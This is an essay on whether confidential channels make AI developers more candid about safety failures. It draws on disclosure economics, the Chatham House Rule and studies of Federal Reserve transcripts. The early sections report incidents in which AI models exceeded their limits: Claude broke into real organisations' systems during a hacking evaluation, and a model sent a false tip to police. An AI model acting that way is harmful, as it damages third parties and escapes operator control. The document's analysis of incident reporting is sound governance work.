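# Does confidentiality make AI developers more candid about safety failures?

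## What is kept confidential, from whom, and how candour can be measured

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them), know much more about how those models fail than outsiders do. Governments, industry bodies and the companies themselves have built private channels for sharing some of that knowledge: closed meetings, unofficial talks between rival countries, schemes for individuals to report mistakes, exchanges between companies, confidential reports to regulators, and contracts for outsiders to test a model. The theory is that people say more when nobody can use what they say against them in public. This is plausible, and it can be tested because it is a claim about behaviour.

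A case from July 2026 shows the decision these channels try to influence. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on 23 July staff began searching the records of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day they had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had been given a hacking exercise and told it was offline, but had broken into the systems of real organisations. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

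An engineer who opens such a transcript has to tell a manager. The company then has to decide whether to tell the organisations whose systems the model entered, the contractor that built the exercise, other developers whose tests may have the same flaw, a government, or the public. Each could respond differently, and some responses would harm the company. Anthropic notified the contractor, Irregular, and the three organisations on 27 July, and published its account three days later.

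### Which failures count

A safety failure can be an incident, a near miss, or a dangerous capability that the developer had not expected or had not contained. In an incident, a model does harm or breaks a limit set by its operator. A near miss could have caused harm but did not. A dangerous capability, such as the ability to give serious help with a cyberattack or a weapon, is a condition of the system rather than an event, so a test may reveal it before anybody has used it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, would call it a hazard because it can lead to a near miss or a harm once the system interacts with the outside world.

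Official definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must have occurred. Under *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, an AI agent causes a "control incident" when it takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance also defines near misses. Legal definitions are mostly narrower. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, report that a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act is mainly harm that has already happened, and that three of the four triggers in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, also require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit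 it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, think that nearly all the incidents they collected from 2026 fall outside the Californian definition, though they leave the legal question open.

A developer could report everything the law requires and still say very little. If AI resembles other fields, most incidents cause too little harm for the law to require a report. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none.

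### The promises inside "off the record"

People use "off the record" to mean quite different promises, which fail in different ways. Under non-attribution, listeners may use what they heard but may not say who said it. With de-identification, the recipient of a report removes the details that would reveal who sent it and can then publish the rest. Both fail when the shared content itself reveals the source.

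Under non-publication, by contrast, the receiver may know exactly what happened and whose failure it was, but may not release that information. A company can also give details to one audience and withhold them from another. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, described improper actions on live websites, some of them belonging to government agencies. The company withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request, and acknowledged that it was giving less detail for that reason, but it had briefed the White House and notified each agency. In early November, Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) named the State Department and the Philadelphia police among them.

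Immunity and privilege limit what others can do with information, but don't by themselves keep it secret. Immunity, or safe harbour, is a promise that a report will lead to less punishment or none. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes one version, which would give firms liability protection or regulatory credit when they disclose near misses. Privilege is a legal rule that keeps a document out of court proceedings. It normally doesn't cover the underlying facts, which an opponent may still prove some other way.

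Hoefer explains why a company would want both. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next accident. A promise not to publish the report does not remove that danger, because a court can often order the company to hand it over anyway.

### The Chatham House Rule

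The best-known non-attribution rule comes from Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, which adopted it in 1927 according to *Chatham House Rule*, a guide from the American research institute Resources for the Future (RFF). In its current wording, when a meeting or part of one is held under the Rule, participants "are free to use the information received" but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of any speaker or other participant.

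An older version of the Chatham House Rule also barred participants from disclosing that information came from the meeting. *The Chatham House Rule*, published by the Estonian think tank ICDS, still includes this condition, but the current wording of the rule does not. A participant can now say that somebody at last week's meeting described a model escaping from its test environment. If only two AI developers sent people, that may be enough to identify the speaker.

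The first half of the Rule lets participants use what they hear. A regulator who learns of an unreported incident may open an inquiry, and a competitor may change its plans, as long as neither reveals the speaker's name or employer. The Rule has no legal force of its own. Chatham House describes it as a "pre-agreed guide", and Political Dictionary's *Chatham House Rule* mentions exclusion from future meetings as the penalty. Chatham House also requires its own members to follow the Rule under their code of conduct, but a court that summons a participant is not a party to these agreements. When Chatham House considers the Rule too weak for an event, it holds the event "off the record", which is stricter, though people elsewhere often treat the two phrases as synonyms.

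### Who hears it, and who is speaking

A safety failure can be kept confidential from several audiences, which differ in what they could do with the information. Peers at other developers can fix the same fault, but can also exploit the news commercially. A custodian, the body that receives and holds confidential reports, may have no power to punish anyone, which makes it safer to talk to but less able than a regulator to force a repair. An outside tester with a testing agreement may see the failure directly, without the company having to disclose it. A foreign counterpart may fear the same accident, but may equally treat an admission as intelligence about a rival's capabilities. The public includes journalists, customers and people who might sue.

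Organisations whose systems a model has reached are another audience, because they need details quickly to secure those systems. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore treat coordination with affected parties, notice to government and publication as three separate practices.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage and legal liability as companies' fears about sharing information. The Forum is the developers' own industry body, so it is likely to stress these fears, and it concludes from them, conveniently for its members, that voluntary sharing should not trigger a duty to report. Still, the fears correspond fairly well to the different audiences from whom information might be kept. Keeping a report unpublished may reassure a company worried about competitors but not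 one worried about a lawsuit.

Individuals have different fears from companies. Wei and Heim, who reviewed reporting systems in nine industries, found that a primary reason people hold back is fear of being identified and then facing reprisal or damage to their reputation. Some of that fear persists even when the system is fully anonymous. De-identification at least addresses this fear for individuals, but it may be nearly useless for companies. The Frontier Model Forum piloted its exchange among six firms, and if one of them submitted an unnamed description of a strange failure, the other five could probably guess which firm it came from.

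An engineer's interests can also conflict with the company's. The engineer may need protection from the employer, while the company wants protection from outsiders and may seek it through confidentiality terms that stop the engineer from talking. A channel that makes companies comfortable speaking therefore does not necessarily make their staff freer to speak, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

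Wei and Heim observe that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because fear of fines deters voluntary reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) offers EU aviation law as a counterexample, since it combines a duty to report with mandatory de-identification and non-punitive treatment of the reporter, and suggests something similar for the AI Act. But aviation law typically shields an individual, such as a pilot or mechanic, while the AI Act places the duty on the company that provides the system. The example shows that a duty and a protection can coexist for individuals, but leaves open whether a corporation, which has shareholders and legal exposure rather than a job to lose, would respond in the same way.

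### Why a count of reports misleads

Candour is the share of known safety failures that a developer tells someone outside, together with how complete, early and accurate the telling is. The obvious way to measure it is to count reports, and the obvious way is wrong. Suppose that N failures occur in a year, that the developer detects a fraction d of them, and that it tells someone outside about a fraction c of those it detects. The number of reports is then

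R = N × d × c

and outsiders see only R. Candour, or at least the part of it that one can count, is c. Take a developer with 100 failures, which detects 40 and reports 20. The next year it again has 100 failures, but better monitoring catches 80, of which it reports 30. Reports have risen by half, while candour has fallen from 50% to 37.5%. A rise in R may equally mean that the models got worse.

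Anthropic's search shows, on a small scale, how detection affects the number of incidents reported. Its July review found three incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company later widened the review and found a fourth, which the July review had missed.

Criminologists call unrecorded crime the dark figure, and Lemieux and Abouzeid apply the term to AI. Some of their evidence that the dark figure is large comes from developers. OpenAI's monitors, for example, covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of the cases it reported. Automatic monitoring of products in use also has gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Near misses are recorded even less often. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*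 (2024) noted that public databases of AI harms did not track them, and Sidhu and colleagues still found no widely adopted system for doing so in 2026. Lemieux and Abouzeid add that the company running the model also controls the record, the labels and the timing.

Measures of delay should also separate the time a developer takes to detect a failure, which reflects its monitoring, from the time it then takes to give notice, which reflects its candour. A model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the department in early October. Hoefer recounts that police complained of a delay of roughly two months, but most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip.

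A company that never looks for failures has no known failures to conceal, so it cannot score badly on c. It also has a reason not to look if lawyers worry that every internal finding may become evidence. A protection might then raise d, by making it safer to investigate, without changing c. Anyone who judges confidentiality by c alone would miss that benefit.

### What would count as evidence

A good comparison looks at reports of the same kind of event before and after a change in protection, and checks them against a count of events that does not depend on the reporters. Other fields sometimes have such a count. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that US aviation's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Several people may know of a bird strike, which makes it more likely to be reported. Most reports came through one central system, but at least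 ten others contributed, and air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports.

A failure inside a developer's own servers may have no outside witness, but some failures leave traces that outsiders can study. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) used the public records of a web-scanning service to trace AI agents' activity back to at least 6 March 2026, two months or more before the incidents then on record. Government testing can supply the total from which failures come. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. But an outside count can give only the share of failures that became public, which is d × c. Separating d from c requires access to what the company knew, through an audit, a court case or an insider.

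Evidence on whether confidentiality raises candour falls into four levels of strength. The strongest comes from randomised experiments, in which researchers assign people by chance to a protected channel or an open one. Any difference in what the two groups disclose is then due to either the protection or luck. These experiments are limited in realism, because no one will randomise legal liability for a real accident at an AI developer.

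The next kind of evidence is a change of law, which alters the rules for real companies on a known date, ideally in some places and not in others. Wei and Heim describe research by Kesari on US data breaches, which found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where states required companies to report breaches to the attorney general. Consumers file those complaints, so the companies do not control the count. However, the count measures harm rather than candour, and the research tests the effect of a duty to report, not of a promise of secrecy. A finding closer to candour from the same research is that, where the law exempted encrypted data, companies stayed silent even about breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key.

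Comparing channels gives weaker evidence, because people choose which channel to use. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. Consumers told shops most often because shops are nearest, not because they offer better confidentiality.

The weakest evidence of candour is testimony from participants that a channel worked. The Frontier Model Forum calls the first year of its information exchange promising and credits it with concrete safety improvements at member firms. That may well be true, and participants sometimes know things that statistics don't capture. But they have an interest in the channel's reputation, and they can seldom say what a company would have disclosed without it.

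## How privacy changes the decision to disclose

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when a firm will volunteer bad news about its own product. They began with the result that, under certain conditions, a firm will disclose everything publicly without a law or a promise to induce it. Those conditions rarely hold for AI developers. Each one that fails gives a developer a separate reason to stay silent, and confidentiality removes only some of those reasons.

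### Why silence can be self-defeating

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a monopolist selling closed boxes of apples. A box can hold anything from zero to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but can't lie, because anyone can open the box later and count. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". By the same reasoning, buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller therefore does best by disclosing the exact number, however low it is.

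Economists call this process unravelling. With several firms, the one with the best news discloses first, to separate itself from the others. That lowers the average quality of the firms still silent, so the next best now has a reason to disclose, and so on down to the worst. Among AI developers, the company with the cleanest test records would publish them, others would follow, and customers would assume that any company still silent had something terrible to hide. A duty to disclose would therefore add nothing to a law against lying.

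Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result in a model where a salesman holds several pieces of data and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. Milgrom notes that the buyer must be able to check even the salesman's statement that he has reported everything he knows. Experts can examine an incident transcript that an AI developer hands over, but they can't easily confirm that the developer hasn't withheld another.

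Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable pieces, up to the number the buyer can absorb. A small government office that received the records of all 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's July review would similarly depend heavily on the company's choice of what to show it first.

### What makes silence pay

Disclosure usually has a cost. Jovanovic's *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) and a 1983 paper by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia include that cost in their models, and unravelling then stops partway.

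Suppose that products are worth between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and that disclosure costs 10. A firm whose product is worth 20 gets 10 either way. If it discloses, it receives 20 minus the cost of 10. If it stays silent, buyers value its product at 10, the average for the silent firms, whose products are worth between 0 and 20. Only firms with products worth more than 20 therefore disclose. If the cost doubles to 20, the cut-off rises to 40. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises Verrecchia's general result that the threshold for disclosure rises with the cost.

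When firms lose something by disclosing, they therefore withhold the worst news and still disclose milder news. This effect is probably stronger for safety failures than in the example, where every firm loses the same 10, because publicity tends to hurt a company more when the failure is more serious.

Jovanovic concluded that the market produces more disclosure than is socially optimal, which is an argument against making disclosure mandatory. Proving quality uses up resources, and part of the firm's gain is merely a better price. But Jovanovic warns that the results seem to depend on special features of the model, especially the assumption that nobody can misrepresent anything. News of a safety failure can also help other developers repair the same fault in their own systems, a benefit that a seller's proof of quality may lack.

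The other obstacle to unravelling is that investors don't know whether a silent manager has anything to report. This can keep managers silent even when disclosure costs nothing. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) uses it to explain why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting what the firm later earns.

On the same scale from 0 to 100, but with no cost of disclosure, an informed firm hides any value below about 41 if buyers think there is a 50% chance that it has investigated its product. This cut-off is the average value of all silent firms, many of which are silent only because they never investigated. If buyers put the chance at 90%, the cut-off falls to about 24. If they are certain that every firm has investigated, no firm can hide a low value.

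This is arguably the most relevant obstacle for AI developers, because outsiders seldom know what a developer has searched for. It also suggests a way to increase candour without secrecy. If developers had to show that they search their transcripts for unauthorised actions, a company that said nothing about the results would look much worse.

### Who else is listening

The discussion so far has assumed that the firm has one audience, which can check its evidence. Disclosure research has mostly kept to that setting, and Jorgensen, Li and Melumad (2022), in *Selective Disclosure, Expertise Acquisition and Price Informativeness*, remark that it has neglected the question of whom a firm tells. A private channel lets a firm choose its audience. Much of what people say in private is also what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements that cost nothing to make, bind nobody and can't be verified.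 Examples are claims that an incident was a fluke or that the next model will be safer.

In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) model a speaker who knows which of two situations is true, and two listeners who will each act on what they believe. The speaker's gain from honesty with one listener is how much better off the speaker is, in a given situation, if that listener believes the truth rather than the lie. In private, a listener can trust the speaker only if this gain is at least zero in both situations. In public, both listeners hear the same message, so the speaker's gains from the two listeners are added together, and the sum must be at least zero in each situation.

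Suppose a developer knows whether an incident was serious or minor. A government safety institute can help fix the fault, so the developer gains 3 if the institute believes the truth in either case. When investors believe the truth, the developer loses 5 if the incident was serious and gains 5 if it was minor. Telling the truth publicly about a serious incident is therefore worth 3 − 5 = −2, so the developer would call every incident minor and the institute would learn nothing. In private with the institute, the developer has no reason to lie. Farrell and Gibbons use the term "subversion" for cases like this, where the presence of one audience prevents honest communication with the other. They suggest that it explains why letters of recommendation are private, and why fully public treaty talks might consist of "vacuous posturing".

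Now suppose that the truth about a serious incident reduces the developer's payoff from investors by only 2. The developer's net gain from telling the truth publicly is 3 − 2 = 1, so a public statement is credible. Investors could not have believed the same statement in a private meeting, but they can believe it in public because the institute's presence gives the developer a reason to be honest. Making this conversation private would not benefit the institute and would leave investors uninformed.

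Privacy can even make a developer less believable to everybody. A company may want a regulator to think that its model is harmless and a military customer to think that the same model is very good at hacking. Neither can trust a private briefing, because the company would make the same claim to that listener whether or not it was true. When the company addresses both together, a lie that helps it with one listener hurts it with the other. If the truth is worth 3 with the listener who welcomes it and −1 with the other, the company gains 2 by telling the truth whether the model is harmless or dangerous, so both listeners can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that would like to look rich to the agencies that rate its bonds and poor to its trade union. Separate confidential briefings may therefore be less useful than one document that goes to everyone.

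A company that can speak credibly may still prefer to say nothing. If the regulator assumes by default that the model is harmless and the customer assumes it is powerful, the company gets a payoff of 3 by staying silent and only 2 by telling the truth. Similarly, Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion, who may keep both in the firm by giving neither any hint about who will get it.

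In this model, a speaker who would be honest with each listener separately would also be honest with both together. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) shows that this result depends on the model having only two possible situations. With three, a speaker can sometimes credibly inform each listener in private even though no public statement would be credible. Incidents come in more than two degrees of seriousness, so the case for privacy may be somewhat stronger than the original model implies. Farrell and Gibbons also leave out reputation, which gives a developer that meets the same officials every month another reason not to lie to them.

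### The threat of being found out

Companies often report their own environmental and safety violations, and *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) explains why this can be rational. An offender will report a violation if the penalty for reporting is no greater than the penalty for concealment multiplied by the chance of being caught. For example, if the authority discovers one in four concealed violations and fines the offender $20 million for each one it discovers, an offender will report if the fine for a reported violation is $5 million or less.

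Kaplow and Shavell argue that reducing fines for offenders who confess need not encourage the offence. If the reduced fine equals the average fine an offender could expect by staying silent, anyone considering breaking the rule faces the same expected fine as before. The authority also saves money because it doesn't have to investigate people who have already confessed. But this argument supports only a reduced fine, not complete immunity. If companies faced no penalty after confessing, they could take less care and avoid punishment by reporting the failures that followed, which is a reason to confine immunity to near misses and honest mistakes.

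A reduced penalty also gives an offender no reason to report a violation that nobody would otherwise discover, since even a tiny fine is worse than none. Kaplow and Shavell find that a self-reporting scheme always justifies some spending on detection. Lawmakers can also penalize silence directly. Under the US law on hazardous substances, a company's failure to report a release can lead to fines or imprisonment on top of any penalty for the release itself.

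### A worked example

These forces can be put into a single calculation. The numbers are purely illustrative. A developer has found a failure, and telling somebody about it brings a benefit of 4, perhaps in technical help or goodwill. Publicity would cost the developer 10 and follows with chance q. Enforcement would cost 4 and follows with chance r. If the developer keeps quiet, outsiders discover the concealment with chance d, and that costs 20. (The letter d stood earlier for the share of failures that a developer detects; here it is the chance that somebody else finds out.) The developer tells if

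10q + 4r − 4 < 20d

The left side is the expected net cost of telling and the right side is the expected cost of silence.

| Situation | q | r | d | Net cost of telling | Expected cost of silence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 8 | 0 | Silence |
| Confidential channel | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Tells |
| Confidential channel, enforcement likely | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | Silence |
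| Confidential channel with immunity | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | Tells |
| Public disclosure, concealment risky | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 | 10 | Tells |

Confidentiality changes the decision here, but only if leaks are unlikely. With r at 0.5 and no risk that the failure would otherwise be discovered, the developer discloses only if q, the chance that its report leaks, is below 0.2. Immunity can't replace secrecy, because a developer with full immunity still faces a net loss of 6 if its report is certain to become public.

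A high enough probability of detection, d, can replace both confidentiality and immunity. The developer discloses publicly once d exceeds 0.4, which is hard to achieve for failures that happen on a company's own servers. The threshold is much lower when disclosure is confidential. In the case where likely enforcement would otherwise deter confidential disclosure, the developer discloses once d is just above 0.03. Occasional audits might therefore replace immunity while preserving the power to punish.

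It is harder to get developers to disclose serious failures. If the harm from publicity is 40 rather than 10, a developer that discloses through the ordinary confidential channel loses 4 + 2 − 4 = 2 overall. The chance of a leak would have to fall below 0.05 for the developer to gain by disclosing. But serious failures more often have victims, who may notice and complain, so d may also be higher.

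A channel can also raise the benefit of telling. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal by Kolt and colleagues, would give other developers' safety information only to companies that contribute their own. If this raised the benefit from 4 to 5, the developer in the third row would tell. But a company could qualify by contributing something minor while keeping a more serious failure to itself. The proposal would send details of how a company builds its models only to government, but would share reports of harms and near misses with other developers and independent experts as well.

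### The decision to look

The discussion so far concerns failures that the firm already knows about. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, ask whether the firm will investigate at all. In their model, each firm can pay to learn how dangerous its product is, and consumers cannot see whether it has done so. They compare a rule that lets firms keep the results private with one that forces firms to publish them.

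Under the voluntary rule, a firm can publish good results and hide bad ones. Consumers become suspicious of silent firms, but only up to a point, because some of those firms really have no results. Firms with bad results benefit because consumers can't tell them apart from firms with none. Under a duty to disclose, a bad result loses the firm sales, so an investigation is worth less to it. Having no results also does a firm less harm, since consumers no longer suspect silent firms of hiding something. Fewer firms therefore investigate, and in the extreme case so few do that the duty produces little disclosure.

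Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, depending on the parameters of their model. Firms investigate more under the voluntary rule, but consumers only get more good news from it because firms still withhold the bad. The extra investigation therefore does little for anyone who wants to hear about safety failures.

The model also leaves out an important reason AI developers look for failures, which is to fix them. Firms in the model decide how much care to take before they learn the results, so they never use what they find to repair the product. A duty to disclose doesn't remove the motive to fix failures, so it probably discourages real developers from looking less than the model suggests, though the effect is very unlikely to be zero.

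Liability affects Polinsky and Shavell's results less than one might expect. Those results still hold if firms pay only when they have been careless. If firms must pay for all harm regardless of care, mandatory and voluntary disclosure become equivalent, because customers who expect full compensation don't mind the risk. But this equivalence doesn't transfer well to AI, where the victims may be strangers rather than customers and a large enough disaster would exceed any company's ability to pay.

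One remedy is to require firms to investigate risks as well as disclose them. Polinsky and Shavell note that a duty to disclose would do no damage if government could perfectly control how much firms investigate. But regulators can only order the tests they think of. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for anyone heavier, and mattress makers to test fire resistance for 30 minutes, but not the toxicity of the smoke. AI regulators would have to write such rules for systems whose abilities change within months.

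Shavell showed that a duty to disclose leads to the best outcome when seller and buyer are equally ignorant before the seller investigates. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) shows that this no longer holds if the seller begins with better information, as AI developers clearly do. A company that has trained a model may have a fair idea of which tests would give embarrassing results, and can leave those tests out.

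A duty to report in confidence lies between the two rules that Polinsky and Shavell compare. Only the regulator learns of a bad result, so the firm loses fewer sales than it would if the result were public, and it has less reason to avoid finding out. Whether this makes much difference depends on whether the firm fears its customers or the regulator more.

The earlier formula for the number of reports (failures × share detected × share told) can be used to compare the effects of greater willingness to disclose and better detection. If a developer has 100 failures, detects 20% of them, and tells an outsider about 30% of those it detects, outsiders receive 6 reports. A confidential channel that tripled the share told, to 90%, would raise the number to 18. Better monitoring that quadrupled the share detected, to 80%, would raise it to 24, even if the developer were no more willing to disclose.

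Tripling willingness to disclose gives outsiders more of what the developer already knows. Quadrupling detection uncovers 60 more failures, which can now be fixed, but it also raises the number that the developer keeps to itself from 14 to 56. If a duty to disclose raised the share of known failures disclosed to 90% but discouraged investigation, outsiders would receive fewer reports than before once detection fell from 20% to below about 7%.

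### What the channels should show

If fear of publicity keeps developers quiet, they should report worse failures through a confidential channel than they publish, not just more failures. If they report mostly minor faults, the channel probably hasn't made disclosure safe enough, or developers don't trust the promise of confidentiality.

Closed meetings under the Chatham House Rule reduce the risk of publicity but leave listeners free to act on what they hear. Speakers are therefore probably franker when no enforcement official is present and when enough developers attend that a remark could have come from any of them. In unofficial talks between rival countries, keeping remarks from audiences at home probably helps most when the subject is accidents that both sides want to prevent. It probably helps little when the rival could exploit an admission, because the rival still hears it.

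Individuals who report their own mistakes, and companies that report to a regulator, may fear punishment more than publicity. If so, immunity should increase reporting more than confidentiality does, and withdrawing immunity should reduce reporting even if reports stay confidential. More frequent inspections should also increase reports to regulators, even if confidentiality doesn't change.

When companies exchange information with each other, they are likely to share faults that affect all of them, because each gains from a common fix, but to be slower to share embarrassing failures unique to one company. Agreements that let outsiders test models work differently, because the tester can find a failure without the developer's cooperation. Under these agreements, developers will probably volunteer more about behaviour that testers can examine than about behaviour they can't.

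The strongest evidence against this reasoning would be a developer publishing a damaging failure under its own name, without legal protection, when outsiders were unlikely to discover it. A few such cases might only mean that the company valued a reputation for openness at more than the 4 in the worked example. If they were common, fear of exposure would be a poor explanation for developers' silence, and there would be less reason to expect confidentiality to make them more candid.

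## Closed meetings where speakers are not named

The simplest confidential channel is a meeting whose participants agree not to name one another afterwards. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* describes one such meeting, held in London on 4 December 2025. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, had brought more than 140 people to a conference called the Athens Roundtable. That afternoon, 36 experts from 12 countries joined a closed session on AI incidents. They came from governments, AI safety institutes, universities, civil society, the OECD, UNESCO and several AI developers.

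The organisers asked the group to find gaps in incident reporting, identify barriers to preventing incidents, and draft recommendations. Participants talked for several hours under the Chatham House Rule, which let them use what they heard but not reveal who had said it. The Future Society then transcribed and anonymised the discussion, and analysed the text with a software platform. In its public report, it set out ideas that gained "notable support", without attributing them to anyone, and cautioned that they don't represent a consensus.

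The Rule mainly protects speakers from people outside the room. An employee of an AI developer can say that her company's emergency plans are poor without a newspaper attributing the remark to her or to the company. But everyone in the room knows who spoke, and at the Athens session those people included officials and staff of rival developers. The transcript is another risk because somebody could leak it or a court could order the organisers to produce it.

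### The Federal Reserve transcripts

The best evidence on whether publicity changes what people say comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, when the Federal Reserve was under pressure from Congress, members learned that the archives held typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish these, and later extended the policy to all future meetings, with a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought their words were private with what they said once they expected the public to read them.

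Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed's interest rate committee, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested a version of that warning on the committee's meetings from 1989 to 1997. At each meeting Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members gave their views, and the committee voted. Meade and Stasavage found that members disagreed aloud with the proposal less often after 1993, after allowing for the state of the economy and the Fed's own inflation forecasts, but voted against it about as often as before. The Fed had published votes all along, so this fits the idea that publicity made members less willing to disagree aloud.

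There is some doubt about the underlying data. In *The FOMC*, Meade (2005) coded spoken disagreement for the same years and reported that voting members objected to the proposed rate in 28% of cases. After two other economists pointed out an error, Meade lowered the figure to 11.8%. Meade maintains that the 2005 article's conclusions still hold, but the correction doesn't cover the 2008 study, so relying on that study alone would be unwise. Even the lower figure is above the 7.5% of votes cast against the proposal, so some members objected in discussion and then voted with Greenspan.

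In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) studied the same change using software that counts words and sorts them into topics. They followed the 19 members who were serving in late 1993 and looked separately at the two main parts of each meeting. Members prepare in advance for the discussion of the economy, but in the discussion of interest rates they have to react to the chairman's proposal.

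| Average per member after 1993 | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | −2.5% (could be chance) | −29% |
| Statements made | −10% (could be chance) | −16% |
| Words spoken | +9.5% (weak evidence) | +30% |
| Numbers cited | +53% | +45% |

When members discussed interest rates, they questioned each other less and gave fewer but longer speeches, which suggests that publicity made them more cautious. They also cited many more figures, so publicity seems to have made them prepare better too.

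These averages could mislead, because the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and may have cut short interjections. Economic debate may also have been growing more technical for other reasons. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings, on the theory that newcomers have more of a reputation still to make. In the interest-rate discussion, newcomers cut their questions by much more than colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed. The gap was equal to about half of the average number of questions before 1993. Newcomers also used less of the language that goes with dissent. In the discussion of the economy, though, they cited more figures and raised a wider range of topics than before. (With Meade and Stasavage's own measure of disagreement, the difference between newcomers and veterans was not statistically significant.)

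Hansen and colleagues weighed the caution against the preparation by measuring how much the topics each member raised in the first discussion reappeared in what others said in the second. They found that newer members became more influential after 1993, particularly over Greenspan, and conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity. Gardner and Woolley go further in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*. They studied transcripts from 1978 to 2007 and argue that the committee's leadership mattered, rather than transparency.

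Secrecy may therefore reduce accuracy somewhat, since people may bring fewer figures if they expect no outsider to check them. The Fed's experience also suggests that delaying the release of a transcript offers limited protection. Members changed how they spoke even though nobody would read their words for five years, so an organiser who promises a similar delay should still expect guarded speech.

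### Two experiments

Other things may have changed at the Fed around 1993. Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012), in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, avoided that problem by assigning publicity at random. In 2010 they worked with VietnamNet, a leading online newspaper, to create web pages for 144 of the 462 delegates to Vietnam's National Assembly. Each page showed the delegate's speeches and questions to ministers, with a scorecard that counted the critical questions. The transcripts were already public, but in files of 200 pages or more, so the experiment compared low publicity with high publicity.

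On average, the pages had no detectable effect on what delegates said. But where the internet subscription rate reached about 8%, the level in Vietnam's two major cities, delegates with pages asked fewer questions, and their direct criticism of ministers was more than 12% lower than the comparison group's. Delegates with pages were also 10% less likely to win re-election in 2011. Malesky and colleagues attribute this mainly to the party elite, which was less likely to renominate these delegates and more likely to place them in hard-to-win districts. They found no sign that voters had reacted.

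The experiment randomized which delegates got a page, but not which ones lived in well-connected provinces, so the finding about the cities is weaker than the overall result. Anderson (2013) disputes that finding in *Sunshine works*, a World Bank paper. Anderson reads the same results as predicting a positive effect for more than 80% of delegates, though one too small to distinguish from zero. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that publicity silences people in general. At most, it suggests that publicity silences speakers who depend on a powerful superior who dislikes public criticism.

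A laboratory experiment comes closer to measuring admissions. Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, put 132 students in Zurich into groups of three, each with two committee members and an observer. The committee had to decide whether a jar was red or blue. Each member had a 25% chance of being an expert. Experts received a ball that matched the jar's colour, while non-experts received one that matched only 55% of the time. Members earned more if the observer thought they were experts, so admitting ignorance in front of the observer could reduce their earnings.

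When the observer saw only the committee's decision, about nine in ten non-experts told their partner they were not experts. When the observer could also read the conversation and see each vote, only about 13% did, and roughly half of the members who claimed to be experts were lying. Committees chose the wrong colour 33% of the time when the observer could see their conversation and votes, and 27% of the time when these were hidden.

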